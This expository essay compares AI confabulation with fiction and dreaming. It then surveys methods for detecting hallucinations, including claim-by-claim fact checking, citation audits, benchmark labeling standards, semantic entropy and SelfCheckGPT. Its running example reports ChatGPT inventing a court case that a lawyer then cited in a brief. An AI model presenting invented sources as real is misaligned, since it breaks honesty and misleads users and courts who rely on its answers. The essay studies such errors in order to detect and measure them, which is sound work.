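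Stories also contradict themselves. Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggests dividing such a fiction into consistent fragments and considers two rules for combining them. The method of intersection counts a claim as true in the fiction only if it is true in every fragment, so neither location is correct. The method of union, which Lewis came to prefer, counts a claim as true if it is true in at least one fragment, so both locations are correct. It still isn't true that Watson had both wounds, because no fragment includes both. A program that accepts any claim with support somewhere in a document in effect follows the method of union, so its users can't assume that two claims it has accepted are true together.

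### Pretending to refer and failing to refer

Lewis's "in the fiction" operator does not by itself distinguish a novel from a fabricated citation. "In ChatGPT's answer to Lee, *Bourguignon* was decided in 2014" is true, and any other fabrication would also become true with such a prefix. The difference is that readers of a novel are entitled to add the operator, while judges reading a legal brief are not.

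Amie Thomasson argues in *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999) that fictional characters exist as abstract artifacts, which people create as they create laws and marriages. On her view, Conan Doyle created Holmes by writing about him, and Holmes will exist as long as there are copies of the stories and people who can read them. Saul Kripke and Peter van Inwagen defended related views. If Thomasson is right, "Holmes" has a referent when a critic says that Conan Doyle created Holmes in the 1880s. But an abstract artifact can't live anywhere, so she also needs something like Lewis's operator to account for "Holmes lived in Baker Street".

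ChatGPT did not create *Bourguignon* in the way a novelist creates a character, and a distinction from Moltmann's *Nonexistent Objects and their Semantic and Ontological Dependence on Referential Acts* explains why. A novelist only pretends to refer to someone, while a person who is mistaken about what exists tries to refer and fails. Moltmann argues that both acts generate an intentional object that does not exist. But the novelist also intends to produce fiction, and because of that intention there is also a character, which exists as part of the work. This is why "The fictional character Anna Karenina exists" seems true, while "Anna Karenina exists" seems false.

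If a novelist had invented *Bourguignon* for a courtroom scene, there would now be a fictional case by that name. Lee tried to refer to a real decision and failed, so her citation has only a nonexistent object. ChatGPT's role is harder to classify. If models have no intentions, ChatGPT neither pretended to refer to a case nor tried to. But Lee had asked for a real case and had good reason to read the reply as an attempt to name one.

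Moltmann supports the account with evidence from ordinary English. "The church mentioned in the guide does not exist" sounds natural, but "The church in the village does not exist" sounds odd unless someone has already spoken of such a church. Moltmann concludes that nonexistent objects depend on earlier acts of reference. On this view, Lee's citation of *Bourguignon* made it possible for the judges to deny that it exists. A simpler explanation for the oddness is that people seldom deny what nobody has suggested. Either way, a denial of existence usually follows an earlier claim, and an investigator can find out whether the person who made that claim was pretending.

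Pretense can also have layers. If a lawyer in a novel invented *Bourguignon* and submitted it, the case would not exist even in the story. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything. In the fiction, Dave's boasts are lies. Lewis admits he can't explain how pretending to be someone who pretends to tell the truth differs from pretending to be someone who tells it. The practical difficulty for a detector is that a single paragraph containing a citation may not show whether the author, a character or no one vouches for it.

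Confabulation and fiction can therefore use the same sentences, word for word, but they differ in the understanding between writer and reader. Lewis, following Walton, describes storytelling as a cooperative game in which the teller pretends to pass on information and the audience pretends to learn it. Lee and the judges were not playing such a game. A story could also come true by accident and still be fiction, as Kripke pointed out, whereas a fabricated citation that turned out to be accurate by accident would become a correct one.

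Labeling a text as fiction doesn't excuse every error in it. In *Fictions that don't tell the truth*, Marsili (2024) argues that fictional statements can mislead but can never be lies. Lewis notes that an author and readers may share an understanding that a story is accurate on general matters. Readers who trust courtroom novels in this way can form false beliefs about the law, so a model that writes one can still mislead them about how appeals work.

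### What a dream consists of

On the orthodox view, a dream consists of hallucinations and false beliefs. Gregory (2024), in *Content determination in dreams supports the imagination theory*, gives the example of a dream about geese, in which the dreamer has a visual experience like that of seeing geese overhead and falsely believes that geese are flying past. On this view, dreaming is a kind of error, as confabulation is.

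The main rival is the imagination view. According to Jonathan Ichikawa, dreamers have mental images like those of a daydream, and they imagine things to be true without believing them. *Imagination and belief in dreams* (Hamdo, 2025) quotes Ernest Sosa's defense of the claim about belief. Sosa argues that believing something in a dream does not entail believing it while dreaming, just as being chased by a lion in a dream does not entail being chased by one while dreaming.

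Gregory's own argument is the most serious objection to the orthodox view of belief. He imagines dreaming that he is an accountant on holiday at a beach. Nothing he sees in the dream supports this, because he would see the same waves if he dreamed he was an electrician. Suppose he nevertheless comes to believe it and stops believing he is a philosopher. He wakes up knowing he is a philosopher, so something must have restored the old belief before he woke, and the same must happen after every such dream. Forgetting the dream would remove the new belief but would not bring back the old one. Supposing he held both beliefs at once doesn't help, because beliefs tend to change other beliefs, and people don't generally wake up with beliefs missing. If he only imagined being an accountant, he never lost the old belief, so nothing had to restore it.

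This argument covers only dream claims that have no basis in what the dreamer seems to perceive and that conflict with what the dreamer already believes. It doesn't apply to the geese. Gregory presents it as an inference to the best explanation and allows that some dreams may include real beliefs and hallucinations.

Gregory also explains how the content of a dream gets fixed. If you picture Angela Merkel and then picture someone who looks exactly like her, the two images may be identical. They represent different people because you have assigned them different content. The philosopher Peter Kung calls this labeling, or stipulation when the added content is a whole proposition, such as that you are an accountant. Gregory adds a third kind, designation. A dream of a bank robbery might jump from the bank to the getaway car to a warehouse at night and last a few minutes, though the story takes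 a day. The dreamer fixes that these scenes belong to one story. Gregory argues that perception doesn't allow such jumps, so the experience isn't a hallucination of the whole day. A 1975 study reported that dreamed events can last up to 100 times longer than the dream, which would undermine his argument. He regards the study as an outlier because in later experiments dreamed actions took at least as long as real ones.

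The imagination view also faces a strong objection based on eye movements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), LaBerge and colleagues found in 2018 that people's eyes follow a moving object smoothly when they see it or dream of it, but not when they imagine it. Their subjects were having lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming, so the result may not hold for ordinary dreams. Another problem is that many people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, still dream. This is evidence against the idea that dreamers produce images deliberately, but Gregory can accept it because he thinks people also imagine things unintentionally.

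Schwitzgebel, in *Three Models of the Experience of Dreaming* (2024), suggests another possibility, which he calls doxastic hallucination ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). People who report a vivid dream may have had only something like a daydream, or no imagery at all, along with a false belief that they were seeing or had seen a richly detailed scene. One reader of his blog, who has no musical training, described dreams of hearing and altering complex orchestral music. The reader probably didn't compose all the parts in his sleep, and may only have believed that he was hearing them. Schwitzgebel agrees that this is a good candidate for doxastic hallucination. He offers the idea tentatively, and his reasons for preferring daydream-like imagery to hallucination are partly introspective, a kind of evidence he distrusts.

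If he is right, two people could give the same sincere report of a dream when only one of them had the experience. More detail in the report would not help tell the two cases apart, since the false belief could include the same detail. A language model's report about its own processing raises a similar problem.

### Telling a dream from waking life

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes recalled that he had often dreamed of sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was in bed. If dreams could be that realistic, he worried, he might be dreaming now. At the end of the book he offered a test. Dreams are often discontinuous, and people in them appear and vanish without explanation. When he can tell where things come from and connect what he perceives with the rest of his life without a break, he is sure that he is awake.

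Thomas Hobbes replied that someone could dream of carrying out the test and passing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* adds that a dream could in fact connect with the course of the dreamer's life. The first problem is that an incoherent dream can seem coherent to the dreamer, and the second is that some dreams are coherent.

Suppose that one dream in twenty fits the dreamer's life and that nearly all waking experience does. If an alert person reads a description of an experience and finds that it fits, that favors waking by about 20 to 1. Now suppose that half of all dreams *seem* to fit while they last, because sleepers are poor judges of absurdity. For someone judging an experience while having it, an apparent fit then favors waking by only about 2 to 1.

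*Bourguignon* would pass a coherence test, because the citation pointed to a real series of reports and supported a point that Lee thought uncontroversial. Searching the reports also tests coherence, but against a source that ChatGPT did not produce. Coherence is much weaker evidence when everything being compared comes from the same source. If a model supplies a case, a summary of it and a quotation from the opinion, they may agree only because the model wrote each part to match the others. Asking the model to judge whether they fit adds Hobbes's problem.

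People act on dreams that they fail to recognize as dreams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on narcolepsy, a sleep disorder in which patients often confuse dreams with reality. Their false beliefs can last for days or weeks, and some have led to legal trouble.

### Reality monitoring in people and in models

Most people can usually tell whether they locked the door or only thought about it. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called this ability reality monitoring and proposed an explanation for it. People have no direct record of where a memory came from, so they infer its source from what the memory is like. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them, such as searching for a word. People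 also use general knowledge, for example to decide that they must have imagined flying.

The method fails when a memory has misleading features. If someone reads a list of related words, a related word that is not on the list may come to mind so easily that it leaves little trace of effort. The person may then remember reading it. In experiments with word pairs, people often report seeing a word they had made up.

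In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted the word-pair task for six open Gemma 3 and Llama models with at least 12 billion parameters. In half the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then rated how related the words were, judged whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. The model completed all the steps in a single reply in one version of the experiment, and in separate conversation turns in another.

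All six models correctly identified 100 percent of the words they had generated. In the version with separate turns, accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9 percent for the smallest Gemma model to 100 percent for Llama 3.3. Ranjan and colleagues caution that the generated word was still in the context window, the text a model can process at once. The models could look back at the conversation and did not need to infer where the word came from.

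The perfect score also means little without the results for the supplied words, because a model that always answered "internal" would get every self-generated word right and every supplied word wrong. The smallest Gemma model showed some of this bias, claiming just over half of the user's words as its own. Llama 3.3 got both kinds right, so its score reflects more than a bias toward answering "internal".

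Copying errors complicate the results. In the single-reply version, the smallest Gemma model failed to reproduce the supplied word in 63.2 percent of trials. If it wrote a different word, "internal" was arguably the right answer about the word it wrote. Whenever it copied the word correctly, it also named the source correctly. With separate turns, its copying errors fell to 10.4 percent, but it identified the source of only 53.5 percent of the words it had copied correctly. Since it had read those words correctly, its mistakes about them were failures to track the source.

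A second experiment introduced a delay. The models first worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs and answered questions about sources only afterward. Without feedback on their answers, they were right about 76.3 percent of supplied words and only 38.5 percent of their own, so the earlier advantage reversed. This gap again reflects a bias in part. Average accuracy across both kinds was 57.4 percent, when guessing would give 50. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated a measure of discrimination that corrects for such biases:

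d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here *H* is the share of self-generated words that the model labeled as its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it labeled as its own, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that can't tell the two kinds of words apart scores 0, however strongly it favors one answer. Most of the models scored close to 0 without feedback, while Llama 3.3 scored about 2 on the shorter test and 1.6 on the longer one.

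When the models were told after each answer whether it was right, the gap between the two kinds of words nearly disappeared, but average accuracy was slightly lower, at 56.6 percent. On the shorter test, Llama 3.3 became better at telling the sources apart, with a d′ of 2.28, but it tended to give higher confidence ratings to its wrong answers than to its right ones (AUROC 0.34).

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the reversal as support for Johnson and Raye, since supplied words should be easier to identify once people or models have to rely on features of the memory. The evidence for this is weak, because a general tendency to answer "external" would produce the same reversal, and most models showed little ability to discriminate. The researchers also left the context window at the software's default length. If the longest conversations exceeded it, the models would have had no access to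 the earliest words.

A model could score perfectly on this task and still fail to identify *Bourguignon* as a fabrication, because the task tests whether a model can tell its own words from the user's. When a lawyer asks for a precedent, the model generates the name whether the case is real or invented, so "internal" is the right answer either way. To detect the invention, the model would have to distinguish names it learned in training from names it made up while answering, and the conversation contains no record of that difference.

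### Where the comparison with dreaming holds

Dreaming, unlike fiction, resembles confabulation in that nobody is knowingly pretending. Gregory's account of labeling suggests another similarity. The identity of a dreamed face comes with the image, so the dreamer doesn't conclude from evidence that the face is Merkel's. ChatGPT likewise produced the name *Bourguignon* and the details of the case in the same process, rather than examining a court decision and working out which one it was. Lee therefore had no act of identification to go back and check.

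How closely dreaming resembles confabulation depends on which theory of dreams is right. On the orthodox view, dreamers accept false claims, much as amnesic patients who confabulate do. On the imagination view, dreaming is closer to making up a story unintentionally, and dreamers may have no false beliefs about the world. Ichikawa points out that they can still be deceived about their own state of mind if they mistake imagining for believing.

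The comparison fails in other respects. Schwitzgebel suggests that a sleeping brain would struggle to sustain finely detailed images without steady input from the senses. A model always has a prompt, and even when that prompt includes a relevant document, the model can produce a claim that conflicts with it. Dreams are also private, so a false report of one is hard to expose, whereas anyone could look up *Bourguignon*.

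Dreamers also wake up, and most then realize without investigating that there was no fire and no lion. Nothing comparable happens to a model at the end of an answer, and its claim stays in the conversation as text that it will process again. In the delayed test without feedback, the models attributed more than 60 percent of their own words to the user, so a model may later treat its own invention as something the user said.

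## Checking claims against the world or a document

A conversation holds no record of which names the model made up, so the most direct way to catch an invention is to compare the answer with an outside source. Programs for grounded checking usually work in four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Retrieve evidence for each claim from a database, the web or a supplied document.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
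4. Combine the verdicts.

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced the best-known version, FActScore, in 2023. They applied it to biographies that language models had written and used Wikipedia as the source. An answer's score is the share of its claims that the source supports:

score(y) = (supported claims in y) / (all claims in y).

FActScore counts a claim as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The average can also hide the one claim that matters. Suppose ChatGPT had given Lee nine accurate claims about workers' compensation and one invented case. The answer would score 0.9. If the program split the citation into three claims (the case exists, it begins on page 947 of volume 114, and a court decided it in 2014), the answer would score 9/12, or 0.75. Lee couldn't tell from either score that she had to remove a case from her brief, so she would need the verdict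 on each claim.

An average also rewards a model that makes one safe claim and stops. Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, a program that checks those answers. SAFE uses a language model to split the answer, search the web for each claim and judge the results, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes. Wei and colleagues combined precision *P*, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of recall *R*:

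F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(S/K, 1).

*S* is the number of supported claims, and *K* is the number a reader would want. If *K* is 64, an answer consisting of one supported claim scores about 0.03 instead of 1.

SAFE agreed with human labels on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76, which suggests that many of the disagreements came from human mistakes.

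Most later systems, several of which *ElementCheck* compares, keep the four steps and change one of them. VeriScore first picks out the claims that a search could settle. DnDScore rewrites claims to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "he" in "He was born in 1949" with the person's name. FaStFact retrieves longer passages than search snippets and saves time by not searching for claims it can already judge with confidence. Skipping the search could let a confabulation pass unchecked if the judging model is also confident in it. Researchers still use the original test sets. *TriQua* (2026), which attaches qualifiers to each claim to preserve its context, was evaluated on FActScore's biographies and LongFact.

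Splitting seems to be the more reliable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, though another 13 were hard to interpret out of context. But even a rare mistake can hide a confabulation. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter may turn an inaccurate statement into an accurate one, such as the correct birth date of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The checker then confirms a claim that the answer never made.

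### What a failed search proves

When a search finds nothing, the result is informative only if the search would probably have found the thing had it existed. Let *m* be the probability that the search misses something real, and assume that it never returns something that isn't. After a failed search,

odds that the thing exists = earlier odds × m.

Suppose an item has a 50 percent chance of existing before a search fails to find it. If the search misses one real item in a thousand, that probability falls to about 0.1 percent. If it misses 95 percent of real items, the probability falls only to 49 percent.

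A citation to a journal article is an example of the first kind. Many articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers. If the cited DOI isn't in the register, the article may still exist, because someone may have mistyped the number. The checker can then look for the title in the journal's table of contents for that year. That list is complete, so if the title is missing there, the article does not exist as cited.

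A working identifier doesn't prove that a citation is real either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane, in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, but their PubMed numbers, which identify records in a medical database, belonged to unrelated papers, so a program that checked only whether the numbers worked would have accepted every reference.

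Suppose a model claims that Ada Holt ran a bakery in an English village in 1911, and a web search finds no trace of her. Most village bakers then left nothing that would appear on the web, so the right verdict is "unverified". The 1911 census would be a better source because it was meant to list everyone, along with their occupations. Her absence from it would count against the claim but wouldn't disprove it, since the enumerators missed some people and some suffragettes refused to be counted.

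Even a complete register is useful only if the program can match a citation to its entry. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers at conferences on language technology. They concentrated on references to the field's main conferences and to the preprint server arXiv, and compared the titles with bibliographic databases. For two titles *s* and *t*,

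similarity = 1 − d / max(|s|, |t|),

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other, and |s| and |t| are their lengths. The program flagged a reference if no title in the databases reached 0.9. One real paper is called "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks", but the search engine Semantic Scholar lists it without the last three words. The shortened title has 60 characters and the full one 86, so their similarity is only 0.70 and the program would flag a real paper.

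The program flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed fabricated references in 295, or 10 percent. The share rose from 5 percent among papers with one flag to 77 percent among those with four or more, because parsing errors seldom occur several times in the same paper. Their criteria were strict, so they regard the total as a lower bound. A study of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), also found that most suspicious references had innocent explanations, such as mismatched metadata. It identified 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

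### When invented works enter the register

A search can find a paper that doesn't exist, which the formula above assumed never happens. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, in the proceedings of a 2024 conference. The proceedings contain no such paper, and the researchers couldn't find one with a similar title anywhere else. Other papers still cite it. Their authors may have copied the entry in good faith, so a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the author used a language model.

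The entry probably came from a reference list, since Google Scholar creates some of its records from citations in other papers. The conference's own archive is more reliable because it holds the papers themselves, so citing a nonexistent paper doesn't add it there. Checkers should use the publisher's record when there is one.

Contamination could also make large audits undercount fabricated citations. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two audits of about 2.5 million papers each. In *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 fabricated citations in biomedical papers. About 1 of every 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one, compared with 1 of every 277 from early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that nearly 147,000 fabricated citations appeared in 2025 across four collections of papers. Both audits used Google Scholar as one of their sources.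 If they accepted a match there as proof that a work exists, they would have missed any fabrication that already had an entry.

*GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on papers with invented references may reproduce them. The same problem affects web searches for *Bourguignon*, which now return many articles about the scandal. A program that counted those articles as support would approve the citation, so it has to check what they report about the case.

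### Choosing a reference world

The verdict on a claim also depends on which source the checker treats as authoritative. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a proposal first released in December 2025, want evaluators to state that choice. An evaluator has to specify three things:

- the reference world *W*, which settles what counts as true for the task and can be a document, a database or a simulated environment;
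- the view *V*, which is the part of that world the model can see;
- the conflict policy *P*, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree.

For a given input *x*, each claim *c* in the answer then gets the value true, false or unknown, which the authors write as T(x, c). The answer is a hallucination if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c.

In their news example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers "Haruki Murakami", but the winner was Jon Fosse. If *W* is the official list of winners, the claim is false, even though the model had no access to the list when it answered. If *W* is a copy of Wikipedia from September 2023, the claim is unknown, because the announcement came in October. An evaluator therefore has to give the date of the reference as well as its name.

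For a summary, *W* is the source document. Liu and colleagues imagine an article reporting that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. A summary that claims the company exceeded expectations is false under this *W*. If the summary also said that the company has its headquarters in Ohio, which the article doesn't mention, many researchers who study summaries would call this a hallucination even if it were true. Under the new definition, whether it is one depends on whether the evaluator treats the article as complete. If so, anything the article leaves out can count as false. Otherwise the claim is unknown and doesn't make the summary a hallucination. Completeness also determines what a failed search proves.

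A claim about a story can be checked against the fictional world or the real one. If someone supplies a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, "He is fictional and has no real address" conflicts with the passage but is true of the real world. Liu and colleagues seem to mix the two worlds in their example about Freedonia, the fictional country in the film *Duck Soup*. They count a claim about its capital as false because a retrieved document explains that the country is fictional and has no real capital. But they count a claim that it has two million people as unknown because its population in the film isn't known. Both claims should fail if they are judged by the real world, while judging them by the film would require checking the capital against the plot.

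The definition is most useful when the reference world is complete. In chess, for example, a program can work out from the board and the rules whether White can capture the queen in one move, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain questions have no complete reference and recommend a limited, dated source instead. They also accept that unknown claims may need separate rules. A model that invents the terms of a sealed settlement is confabulating, but the definition doesn't count its unsupported claim as a hallucination because the claim is unknown rather than false.

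### How benchmarks label an answer

Researchers who test a detector need to know which answers in their test set are confabulations. They usually have a program compare each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two standards that such a program might apply to an answer *a* and a reference *R*:

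- faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains any claim that *R* does not support;
- factual correctness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains a claim that contradicts *R*, or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

Suppose the question is the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". "Lyon" fails both standards, as does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is wrong. If an answer gives Paris and adds a true detail, the detail is a hallucination under the faithfulness standard, but the answer is sound under factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues' instruction for factual correctness includes the rule that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference".

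They put 300 questions from three public collections to three small open models, which produced 900 answers. One person labeled every answer for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference wasn't enough. A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

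κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two people reached a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Seven language models then judged the same answers under each standard. The table shows how four of these models judged the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. The first person had labeled 51 percent of those answers as hallucinations.

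| Judge | Labeled as hallucinations: faithfulness | Labeled as hallucinations: factual correctness | κ with the human labels: faithfulness, then correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 59% | 0.02, 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 54% | 0.19, 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 52% | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 13% | 0.28, 0.22 |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, changing the instruction cut the apparent hallucination rate for the same answers by 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under both instructions, apparently because it already tended to accept true details that the reference omits. Llama-3-8B became much worse at catching errors, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations under the factual standard. Reliable judging therefore requires both a capable model and suitable instructions.

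The factual instruction was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness instruction, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by writing a structured faithfulness instruction and a terse factual one. The improvement came from the change in standard, and structure had no detectable effect. Long answers were still harder to judge. Under the factual standard, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of at least 96 tokens.

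These labels affect how well detectors appear to work. Many studies of ungrounded detectors label an answer as correct if it scores high enough on ROUGE-L, which measures how many of its words match the reference in the same order. Even with a threshold fitted to part of the human-labeled data, ROUGE-L reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47 in this experiment. A detector with a high AUROC on such labels may partly be predicting which answers are worded differently from the reference. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare short answers with the expected ones, but labeled the individual claims in their test biographies by hand.

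### Current rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from October 2026, gives recent figures for frontier models. The questions in Artificial Analysis' original version came from academic and industry sources and covered 42 topics, including law, health and software. The benchmark sorts responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted, and defines the hallucination rate as

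incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. The denominator leaves out every correct answer, so these figures are not the percentage of all answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best net score, 54. If that score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, the model got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. Excluding abstentions and partly correct answers, about 7 percent of its answers were wrong. The same results can yield a rate of 5, 7 or 11 percent, depending on which responses are counted in the denominator.

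A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. Before the October update, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1 percent. The benchmark also doesn't isolate confabulation, because misconceptions learned from the training data and inventions both count as incorrect.

Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule in a benchmark of legal work. It checks each document a model writes against the task's source files and gives no credit to any document that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. This rule suits legal briefs better than an average score does.

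OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error that the user had flagged. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, since it selected them because they contained errors. The selection may also favor a new model, because older models failed on these questions, and it leaves out conversations in which users didn't notice the error.

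## Comparing repeated answers and questioning the model

A lawyer with no access to the law reports can still ask ChatGPT about *Bourguignon* in several new conversations. If it names a different judge each time, at most one of the answers can be right. Ungrounded methods like this apply to sealed settlements and village bakers as well as to published cases. They can miss confabulations, however, because a model's invented answers can agree with each other.

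### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word would exaggerate how much they vary, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sort the answers by meaning first. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments.
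2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities P(c):

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), with the sum running over all groups c.

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It is 0 if every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups.

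A language model, or a smaller model trained to recognize entailment, makes the comparisons in step 2. Small differences in wording can matter. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. But the rule can also separate answers that most readers would accept as the same. "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse, so the method wrongly flagged answers about the launch of a television service as confabulations.

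Step 3 depends on whether the model's provider reveals token probabilities. If it does, the program can calculate how likely each answer was. The product of these probabilities shrinks with every additional token, so the program instead uses the exponential of the average log probability per token and rescales the totals to add up to 1. Otherwise, it uses each group's share of the samples. The two versions performed about equally well.

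Suppose someone asks a model ten times which judge wrote the opinion in *Bourguignon*. Four answers name one judge, three name a second, two name a third, and one names a fourth. Using shares of the samples,

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats.

Ten answers naming ten different judges would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten answers name the same judge, the entropy is 0, even though the opinion never existed. A fabrication that the model repeats consistently therefore gets the same score as a well-known fact.

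High entropy can also occur without confabulation. Lee asked ChatGPT for a case that supported a point of law, and many real cases might have supported it. Ten samples could have named ten different real decisions, and the entropy would still have been 2.30. The measure is informative only if the question has one right answer, so it is better to ask about the details of a case the model has already named.

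### How well it predicts wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The models answered in about a sentence, without consulting documents. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

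| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability of the word "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Spread of the answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Output of a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. An AUROC of 0.79 still means that when a right answer is paired at random with a wrong one, the right answer has higher entropy about one time in five.

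The labels in this experiment recorded whether an answer was wrong, not whether it was arbitrary, so a misconception that the model repeats every time counts as a miss. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations in their sense. They also point out that a trained classifier could in principle catch every kind of error. Since it did worse than semantic entropy, they infer that arbitrary answers make up a large part of the errors. That inference is weak, because the classifier may have been poor.

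Biographies need an extra step because two samples may cover different parts of a person's life. The researchers had a program split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The program computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim, taken together, and averaged the results across each claim's questions. This method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

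Sampling ten answers per question and comparing all 45 pairs takes a lot of compute. With fewer samples, counting tends to underestimate the entropy. Three samples can't yield more than ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, and one sample always yields 0. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) instead start with a range of beliefs about the group probabilities and update them with each sample. They also use the fact that a group is at least as probable as the distinct answers already found in it combined. If one sampled answer has a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together have at most 0.1, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is probably low.

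On average, their estimator matched the AUROC of the original method with 59 percent of the samples. It can also keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

### Checking a passage against further samples

*SelfCheckGPT* takes a more direct approach to longer texts. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, who introduced it in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), draw several further responses to the same prompt and check each sentence of the original response against them. In the version that worked best, a language model reads one sample at a time and decides whether it supports the sentence. Leaving aside unclear verdicts,

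score = (samples that do not support the sentence) / (all samples).

If 18 of 20 further biographies fail to support a sentence about someone's education, the sentence scores 0.9. A biography that never mentions education also counts as failing to support the sentence, so the method can flag a true detail that few biographies would include. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model a question about each claim.

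Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about individual people. It outperformed the alternatives they tried, including some that used token probabilities. But checking 20 sentences against 20 samples takes 400 judgments, and they acknowledge that this much computation may be impractical. They also note that a sentence given a single score can contain both a true claim and a false one.

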